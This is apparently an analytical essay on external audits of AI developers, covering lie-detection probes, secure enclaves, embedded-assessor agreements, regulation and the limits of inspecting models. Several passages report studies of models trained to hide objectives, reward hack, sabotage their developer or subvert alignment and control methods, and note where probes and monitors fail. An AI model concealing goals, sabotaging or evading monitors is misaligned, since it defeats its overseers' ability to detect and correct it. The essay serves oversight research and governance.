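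In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer received one query but returned the model's response to another. The researchers made this hard to spot by choosing a similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated response would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

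The probes' performance depended mainly on what they could access. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of data or compute. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the layer nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes seldom helped.

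Together, these gains raise the average score to only about 0.69, so the probe was often inconclusive even with full access. An auditor might do better with a zero-knowledge proof, which would expose the substitution.

For lie detection, the researchers used conversations in which a system prompt asked the model to tell the truth or told it to deceive. The probe saw the user's question and the model's reply, but not the system prompt. The hidden layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when data was plentiful.

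These results also show how far conversations and access to hidden layers can substitute for each other. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer. The benefit varied widely between models. From the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on the Mistral model, where more data could make up for the missing layers.

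The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind they had trained on to 0.67 on others, such as a model falsely denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. More training data usually made this worse, as did more access for one kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned details specific to the original setting. Auditors rarely have labelled examples of the lies that matter, so the lower score is probably a better guide to how the probes would perform in an audit.

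Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. Their results support this for tests of a model's behaviour. But "access" in their experiments means access to the model's internals, and the researchers leave documentation and deployment logs to future work. The study therefore does not measure the value of code, configuration or logs, or show whether more queries could make up for missing logs.

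### Why developers limit access

Developers have strong reasons to keep outsiders away from their systems, and Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) give the fullest account of them in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. When they wrote, the most advanced commercial models already cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and anyone who copies the weights gets the benefit of that spending. Training methods are valuable too. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival could save a great deal by learning a few techniques.

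An auditor who reads a company's training code keeps that knowledge after the audit. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Even limited access can reveal more than a developer intends. For example, researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture.

The security objection applies especially to artifact inspection. Knowing a classifier's threshold, its known weaknesses and which accounts are exempt would greatly help an attacker. An auditor's record of an unscreened route to a model would also show an attacker how to bypass the safeguard. Each auditor's account also gives attackers another possible way into the company's systems. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes how phishing, carelessly stored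 passwords, disgruntled contractors or state espionage could compromise remote evaluations. If someone stole the weights, the consequences would fall on the public as well as the company.

Logs also contain the conversations of people who never agreed to let an auditor read them. Training data may include personal information too. Bucknall and colleagues note that transferring such data could conflict with European privacy law even if nobody publishes it.

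Secure access also takes staff time and can delay a release. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accordingly describes the forum's member companies as using outside assessments "where appropriate".

Some motives for secrecy deserve less sympathy. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer might hide its training data to avoid copyright claims, or obscure version details so it can submit one model for testing and sell another. Casper and colleagues add that deeper access could expose poor risk management. An auditor can't easily tell why a developer has refused access, so it is reasonable to ask which specific harm the developer fears and whether a safer form of access would prevent it.

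### On-site work and clean rooms

Auditors can often inspect sensitive material without taking a copy. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, for example, visit nuclear facilities in person. An AI developer can similarly have auditors work in its offices on company computers, with accounts that expire automatically and a record of every file they open. Confidentiality agreements with penalties add some protection against auditors disclosing what they remember.

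In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred option but thought requiring it internationally was unfeasible, because governments might suspect foreign inspectors of spying and no global authority existed to send them. They thought voluntary visits were possible in the meantime. METR's investigators have since worked at OpenAI's offices.

Companies negotiating a merger face a similar problem, because they must examine each other's secrets while they are still competitors. Brundage and colleagues describe two solutions these companies use. A clean room is an isolated physical or digital space for studying sensitive information. A clean team is a group of people who may see that information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. In an AI audit, two members of a clean team could read the routing code and tell their colleagues only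 which entry points lack a classifier.

Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could reduce the risk of leaks from auditors to about the level developers already accept from their own staff. Employees may even be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. This argument is a good answer to the worry about trade secrets but a weaker one to the worry about security, because auditors add to the number of people with access.

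### Secure enclaves

Auditors also have secrets to protect. Test questions that a developer sees may end up in a later model's training data, and questions about weapons or hacking may contain dangerous information. Bucknall and colleagues note that most evaluators reach a model through the developer's own servers and have to trust the developer not to record what they send. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers knew the official emissions test in detail. An AI developer could cheat even more easily, since it usually knows when it is being tested and controls the system throughout.

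In one proposed arrangement, which protects only the developer, auditors write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs the tests on the real model and data. Casper and colleagues like its flexibility, but Bucknall and colleagues object that the developer has to read and approve all the auditors' code.

A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a trusted execution environment, the same kind of protected hardware that providers can use for remote attestation. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the questions, and only the agreed results come out. Published trials have moved from a stand-in model to a commercial one:

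- OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used an enclave on NVIDIA H100 hardware to test an open-source model, which stood in for Anthropic's own, on a set of biology questions.
- In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Its partners tested a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the questions came from Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Google's security, legal and engineering staff all took part.

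The Google trial is the stronger evidence because Google had a real commercial secret to protect. However, Flash Lite is one of its smaller models, and in both trials the evaluators only ran benchmarks. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that is still only a proposal. It would also let auditors record a model's activations and alter them during a test, while the weights stayed inside the enclave.

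### Staged disclosure

An auditor can begin with the least sensitive records and ask for more only when something does not match. To check where a classifier runs, the auditor might first request daily totals of requests and classifier decisions for each entry point. If 10,000 requests on one platform have no classifier decision and no approved exemption, the auditor can ask for that platform's routing rules. The auditor would need to read conversations only to find out what people did on that platform.

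Developers can protect users further by adding random noise to the totals, a technique called differential privacy. The noise has to be small compared with the differences the auditor is looking for. If it typically shifts a total by about 1,000, an auditor could still see a gap of 10,000 requests but not one of 200. An auditor looking for rarely used routes would need exact figures, perhaps viewed on site.

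The same approach works for the auditor's findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while publishing a summary or redacted version. If the auditor finds an unscreened route, they can state in the public version that the screening claim was false but leave out how to use the route until the company closes it.

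Together, these methods resolve much of the objection to inspecting code, settings and logs, because an auditor can do most of that work without accessing the weights or reading users' conversations. The published enclave trials tested how models answer questions, so they provide little evidence that enclaves would suit these inspections. The evidence for direct access is stronger, because METR's reviewers used it to find the gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

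## Who grants access and who controls what is published

METR's reviewers found the gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring because OpenAI had given them access. Most outside inspection of AI developers depends on such permission. The developer chooses the inspectors, decides what they can see, and usually has some say over what they publish. A few laws now give outsiders rights beyond what the developer allows, but most of these laws concern documents.

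### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal, which would give the evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept to its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whether or not other companies followed.

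OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12, after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people in the field (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, because employees differ in what they can see. Its most useful feature for an auditor is probably the freedom to look around. An auditor who can search internal messages and talk to any engineer may learn of a system nobody thought to mention, such as a contractor platform with its classifiers off. An auditor who receives only an agreed list of materials is much less likely to discover such a system.

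OpenAI published more detail on September 22. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and a safety case as a structured argument built from such claims. OpenAI wants assessors to judge whether the evidence in a safety case holds up and whether staff followed the conditions the case sets. The second question calls for inspecting systems, since a team can write a sound safety case and then not follow it. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

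### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Сизов reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were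 justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

Those terms are close to the September pledge and more generous than those of METR's study, begun in August, of the pace of Anthropic's research. According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that study, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

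Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company sped up its research would help a competitor do the same. In its July 2026 proposal for assessing training runs, Apollo Research points out that some secrets, such as training data, are valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can protect them by limiting how much data leaves its machines. Others, such as a detail of an algorithm, fit into a few sentences, so a developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements and control over the published text, which helps explain why redaction is so hard to avoid.

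Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR's estimate was also very uncertain, and an outsider would need the evidence that Anthropic removed to narrow it down.

It is unclear whether the October terms would have produced a fuller report. Benchmark scores for unreleased models do not clearly fit any of the categories Anthropic gave as examples, but Anthropic did not present those examples as a complete list. METR's first assessments under the new terms should show how narrow the categories are in practice.

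### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's earlier contracts gave outsiders much less freedom. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with organisations that tested models before release. These organisations needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. The excerpts also define the agreements' terms as confidential, so an assessor bound by them could not freely tell readers which restrictions it had worked under.

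On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.
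- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model's attempts earn scores. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses internally to detect deception and similar behaviour.

OpenAI says assessors can receive checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with engineers, depending on the assessment (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Auditors need these materials, and few outsiders had seen any of them a year earlier. METR can also set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected.

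But the agreements let assessors do much less than an employee can. Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

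Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is partly justified because an engineer can be wrong about a system that another team runs. But it is a serious obstacle when an employee reveals that the company doesn't follow its own policy, since the company then has to confirm an embarrassing fact. The employee's remark could still help Apollo decide which logs or settings to request, but OpenAI decides whether to provide them. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

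Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most candid account of the terms of access. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, their full chains of thought, selected tests and many old transcripts. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-like access. It will disclose which further requests OpenAI approved or declined, and the two organisations intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

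The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the assessment includes at least one such model. An internal model called HPIM was behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face case. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a dangerous tendency in a model like HPIM, the full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would not see them.

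The table compares OpenAI's 2025 contracts with three of the newer arrangements.

| | OpenAI's 2025 contracts | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tests of models before release | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Subversion by models, in training, tests and internal use | Selected alignment tests |
| Duration | Varied with the test | Ongoing, under Anthropic's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
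| Redaction | OpenAI could withhold any confidential information | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Control over publication | OpenAI had to approve the text | No veto | Employees' statements need confirmation | Transluce controls the text, but can't report on internal-only models |
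| Freedom to describe restrictions | Terms confidential | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows an improvement in the OpenAI agreements. If an assessor can report that it asked for the routing logs and the company refused, readers can use that to judge the rest of the report.

Apollo used that freedom within three weeks. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company intended to give, and said discussions were continuing. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes a memo in which Nightingale judged the access insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. The two sides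 had not settled the dispute by December 5. If Meinke's description is accurate, the scope is much narrower than the one OpenAI announced in November, which already fell short of Altman's pledge.

### Proposals for better terms

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on September 21 by a research organisation that studies AI governance, sets out seven things that an agreement has to settle: scope, how assessors gather information, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It recommends that developers start immediately with at least three areas:

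1. the monitoring of AI agents inside the company;
2. the security controls and permissions that limit those agents;
3. the alignment of the models.

OpenAI's pilots mainly cover the first and third. The second is well suited to artifact tracing, because an auditor can compare an agent's actual permissions with those the company says it has.

GovAI wants assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Configuration drift is a good reason for this, since a company can change a monitor the day after a six-week visit ends. Continuous access would also reduce the delay that made METR's review of Anthropic's February report out of date by the time it appeared. But it would cost considerably more. METR's eleven-week study of a single question at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and roughly fifteen interviews, according to Bot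 Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

GovAI also asks for clear escalation mechanisms, meaning an agreed route for an assessor who finds something urgent or can't get what they need. Transluce takes disagreements first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it can also go to the committee directly. This helps when a middle manager is being obstructive, but it helps less when the company's leaders and the committee both disagree with the assessor, because the route ends inside OpenAI.

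Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to organise the work around developers' safety claims, which assessors would try to verify or falsify. Apollo again has a stake in its own advice. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors:

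| Claim | Evidence an assessor would need |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks, answers and scores |
| Strong tests find no tendency towards it | The model, and the ability to design new tests |
| No model attempted it during internal use | Transcripts of internal use, and proof that they are complete |
| The company would detect the reasoning behind it | Monitors, with examples that they ought to catch |

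Companies seldom say anything specific enough to check, which hinders artifact tracing. The claim-based approach removes this obstacle and makes the effect of a narrow scope easy to see. The first and third claims cover everything that happened in training or internal use, so one clear counterexample would refute them, but an assessor needs to see nearly all of the records to confirm them. By examining one part of one model's training, Apollo could find a case in which training rewarded subversion. If it found none, it would have learned little about the rest of the training and nothing about internal use.

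The weakness of this approach is that the developer writes the claims and can omit whatever it would rather not discuss. Apollo partly avoids this by specifying the claims itself. An assessor also needs some time for open-ended searching, when access to messages and to employees the developer has not approved would matter most.

### What governments require

Faisal reports that OpenAI has argued against publicly led oversight, saying that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most capable models and that companies can keep the industry safe by hosting outside organisations. OpenAI may be right that the government lacks the staff, but a government can require inspections without carrying them out itself. Existing rules vary widely in how far they require such inspections.

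| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach running systems? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, with a December 31 deadline on auditors | It depends on what each company agrees with its auditor |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No routine inspection, only documents and reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No routine inspection, only documents and reports |
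| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | It can, if auditors look beyond documents |
| EU AI Act, Article 74 | Depends on when the rules for high-risk systems apply | Yes, including source code, as a last resort |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Applies since August 2, 2026 | Yes, including source code, on request |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of company pledges. As Anthropic describes it, signatories promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which does not specify how much the outsiders would see. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, though he thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. If OpenAI and Mowshowitz are right, a company can satisfy the accord by granting a few weeks of closely limited access.

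California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, who may know undocumented facts about a running system. The law gives outsiders no right to inspect anything, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A mismatch between a framework and the actual settings could therefore have legal consequences if someone discovered it. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that forgot about one route to its model might not have broken it.

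New York's RAISE Act is similar. The state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in the trade publication The Paypers. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Requiring an audit does not determine how thorough it is. An auditor might confirm that a company has a policy on safety classifiers and that staff have signed it, or might compare request counts with classifier decisions at each entry point. Either could be called an independent audit,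 so the law's effect will depend more on the standard of evidence auditors apply in 2028 than on the fact that audits occur.

The European Union's AI Act gives authorities the strongest powers on paper. Article 74 lets national authorities demand the source code of high-risk systems, which include some that employers use to select job applicants. They can do this only if they need the code to assess whether the system complies, and if they have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems. Until those requirements apply, authorities have little to check the code against.

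Article 92 covers general-purpose models, the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI make. The Commission can evaluate a model when the documents it requested are not enough to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can request access through the company's interface or by other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses access risks a fine.

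Under Article 74, and under the first ground in Article 92, the authority examines the system only after documents have proved inadequate. This sensibly limits intrusion, but it works badly when a document is wrong and looks complete. Anthropic's February report gave a regulator no obvious reason to suspect the contractor platforms. The second ground in Article 92 avoids this problem because it does not require the documents to be inadequate first.

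Article 92 also refers to access to the model, but the evidence about a safeguard is often in the routing rules and exemptions around the model. The article's reference to other technical means may cover these, though a company could dispute that.

### Who pays, chooses and accredits the auditor

METR took no payment for its study at Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Transluce is also taking no money for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors in 2025, and some declined. Payment never depended on the results.

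Refusing payment removes one source of pressure on an evaluator, but the developer still decides whether to invite it back. An evaluator whose reputation depends on seeing inside the leading companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

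METR's record is better than this criticism implies. It told readers that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold when the company's public report suggested otherwise, and it reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo's public complaint in December is further evidence that an invited assessor can be blunt. But both organisations can only publish and persuade, so the point about authority still stands. Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where supervisors work inside the largest banks, but those supervisors answer to a regulator, and a bank can't ask them to change conclusions it dislikes.

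Developers also have some control over which individuals take part. OpenAI has to approve Transluce's staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are legitimate concerns, but the company could also use the process to keep out a persistent critic. Publishing the number of people it rejected, with the general reason for each rejection, would make that harder to hide.

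Some conflicts of interest are commercial. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which fits its stated audience. The work may well make training safer, but Goodfire's conclusions provide weaker independent assurance than METR's or Transluce's. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, is a consultancy that earns its revenue from corporate clients.

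In these arrangements, the developers and assessors largely set their own standards of independence. Anthropic says evaluators should have relevant expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Apollo Research excludes staff from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. None of these rules comes from a body that could bar an auditor from practising for breaking them.

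AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, is the nearest thing to a common standard in the OpenAI agreements. Transluce will use it in its final report to document the conditions it worked under, which will make assessments at different companies easier to compare. AEF-1 does not license assessors, so readers still have to judge from an assessor's published work whether the assessor is competent to trace a classifier through a company's routing code.

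## What inspection of artifacts cannot establish

Even an assessor with access to every file and complete freedom to publish could not answer some questions by inspecting a deployed system. Nobody can yet read a model's weights as an engineer reads code. The developer may have prepared the system for the inspection, and can change it the day after. The files also seldom explain why staff made a particular choice.

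### Weights are not readable as code is

An auditor can point to the line of routing code that lets a request skip a classifier, but can't read a model's weights this way, because they are billions of numbers that training adjusted together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes two obstacles to reading them directly. First, a single neuron, one of the small units that make up the network, contributes to several computations depending on the context. Second, researchers can redescribe the network in terms of cleaner components, but two components that never act together may still have a strong connection between them, which an auditor could easily mistake for something the model uses.

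Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the internal workings of models completely. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in December 2025.

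Both teams still study models' internals. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and bases some of the monitors it uses on such tools. Lindsey cautions that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. They are also becoming more necessary, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an auditor who reads only its transcripts may miss more than with an older model.

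An auditor who knows what each neuron in a model responds to still has to work out whether thousands of them together pursue a hidden goal. This would be true even if neurons are as easy to interpret as Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, suggests in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that neurons in an early image model looked hopelessly tangled mainly because of ordinary design problems. With later design improvements, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis about neural networks in general.

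### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor can look for a particular problem without understanding the whole model. Anthropic tested this in 2025 with an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a known problem and other teams try to find it. The first team gave the model a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers), and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues attribute the successes to access to the model's weights and training data, and note that the team limited to the model's API failed.

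That result favours deeper access, but four teams are a small sample, and the result does not separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. People also can't replay the game once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described giving the same challenge to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. A single agent solved it 13 percent of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Tools for examining the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to solving the challenge.

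Sheshadri and colleagues' larger test gives less support to inspecting internals. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the guesses included the correct behaviour 35.5 percent of the time. The best additional tool raised the rate to 58 percent by using a second model to write many fragments of text for the tested model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined or altered the model's internals raised the rate for some models and lowered it for others. On the hardest type of model, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

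The investigator in that study was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often failed to use the evidence its tools produced. It also had no tool for searching training data. The study is therefore weak evidence against white-box access in general, but it shows that an auditor can have access to a model's internals and gain nothing from it.

Auditors can succeed when a model makes less effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not wrongly flag either of two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

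Auditors cannot certify with current methods that a model has no hidden objective. They can reasonably report that a specified search found none, along with how often the same search finds objectives that researchers have planted. That rate may overstate the search's reliability, since Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training.

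### Code without its weights and settings

X, the social network, has published much of the code that chooses posts for its users' timelines. When it first did so in 2023, it said that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, tested how far an outsider could get with the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and followed each decision back through the code until they reached its source or something X had left out. They then sorted the components into four classes:

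| Class | What X published | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and the values it uses | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II | The logic, but not the values used in production | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III | Only the call to an outside service or model | The step that attaches annotations from Grok, the company's language model |
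| IV | Only a name | An internal table of "evergreen" posts |

In the class II example, the code sets the factor to 0.75 by default, but X can override this in production. Suppose a post from an account the viewer follows scores 0.60 and a post from a stranger scores 0.70. With a factor of 0.75, the stranger's post falls to 0.525 and ranks second. With a factor of 0.9, it falls only to 0.63 and ranks first. Someone who has read all the code but doesn't know the production value cannot tell which post the viewer would see first.

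Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such dead ends in code that X's service uses. The components that filter and rank posts were in classes III and IV. The release also contained 36 references to missing settings in old code that the 2025 system never reaches. An auditor who did not check whether the system used this code would have reported those references as gaps too.

X published a new version of its algorithm in January 2026 that uses a Grok-like model to predict which posts a viewer will like or share. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that the company left out the model, its training data and, "for security reasons", how much each kind of engagement counts. In 2023, outsiders could at least learn that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

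X (2026) has since added a small trained model of about 3 gigabytes, so outsiders can now run the process from start to finish. This helps them learn how the parts fit together, but the small model may rank posts quite differently from the one X uses.

An auditor inside the company could fill many of these gaps by requesting the information that inspection failed to reveal. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets regulators demand that very large platforms explain the design and logic of their recommendation systems. But even with the ranking model's weights, the auditor would, as with any other model, have to run it on test cases to learn how it ranks posts, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's fraud model.

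### An inspection describes one moment

Bekavac and Mayer's audit appeared in November 2026, ten months after X published the newer version of its code. Their findings about the 2025 code may be correct and still be a poor guide to what users see now.

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to how quickly each part of a company changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year. A new release, training run or serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated tools would continuously monitor the settings and the model's public behaviour.

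Another proposal is "live certification", in which each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. A simpler alternative is a certificate that expires on a fixed date.

Monitoring matters more than a certificate's expiry date if a developer changes its settings often. Suppose a certificate lasts 90 days and an engineer disables a safeguard on a random day in that period. If nobody checks until renewal, the certificate will have been wrong for 45 days on average. An automated daily check would reduce that to about half a day, provided it covers that safeguard.

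Deciding which changes are material is harder. Financial auditors have established thresholds for materiality, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have not agreed on what should trigger a new review, such as how much a model's capabilities must increase. If the threshold is too low, certificates will lapse so often that customers learn to ignore the warnings, but if it is too high, a developer could make many small changes that together leave the certificate meaningless. Other industries offer only partial guidance. An aviation company must seek an amendment to its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements, but AI developers may update their systems far more often.

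The size of a change is, by itself, a poor test of whether the change is material. An engineer can exempt 50,000 people from a classifier by editing one line, while a redesign of the app's menus may have no effect on safety. It seems better to define materiality separately for each claim. For the claim that a classifier screens every request, any new route or exemption is material, and software can detect many of these. For the claim that a model can't give serious help with weapons, the auditor has to choose how large an increase in test scores counts as material, and there is no agreed threshold. The auditor should at least set one in advance, so that the developer can't decide after a change that it was too minor to report.

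### Selected or specially prepared systems

Volkswagen's cars lowered their emissions when they detected an official test. An AI developer could similarly turn on a classifier for an auditor's visit, or supply logs only from the products it monitors best. Deeper access to the model only partly solves this problem. In Goyal and colleagues' manipulation experiment, it was more useful than extra data or computing power for detecting that a developer had substituted one response for another. But an auditor can't tell from a model's internals whether a classifier was off the day before the visit or whether some logs are missing.

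Auditors can make this kind of deception harder in several ways, most of which Brundage and colleagues recommend for the highest levels of assurance:

| Method | What it could expose | Feasible in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of logs | Problems in records the developer would not have chosen to show | Yes, if the auditor draws the sample from complete logs |
| Whistleblower channels | Systems or incidents that the company did not disclose | Yes; California already protects whistleblowers at large developers |
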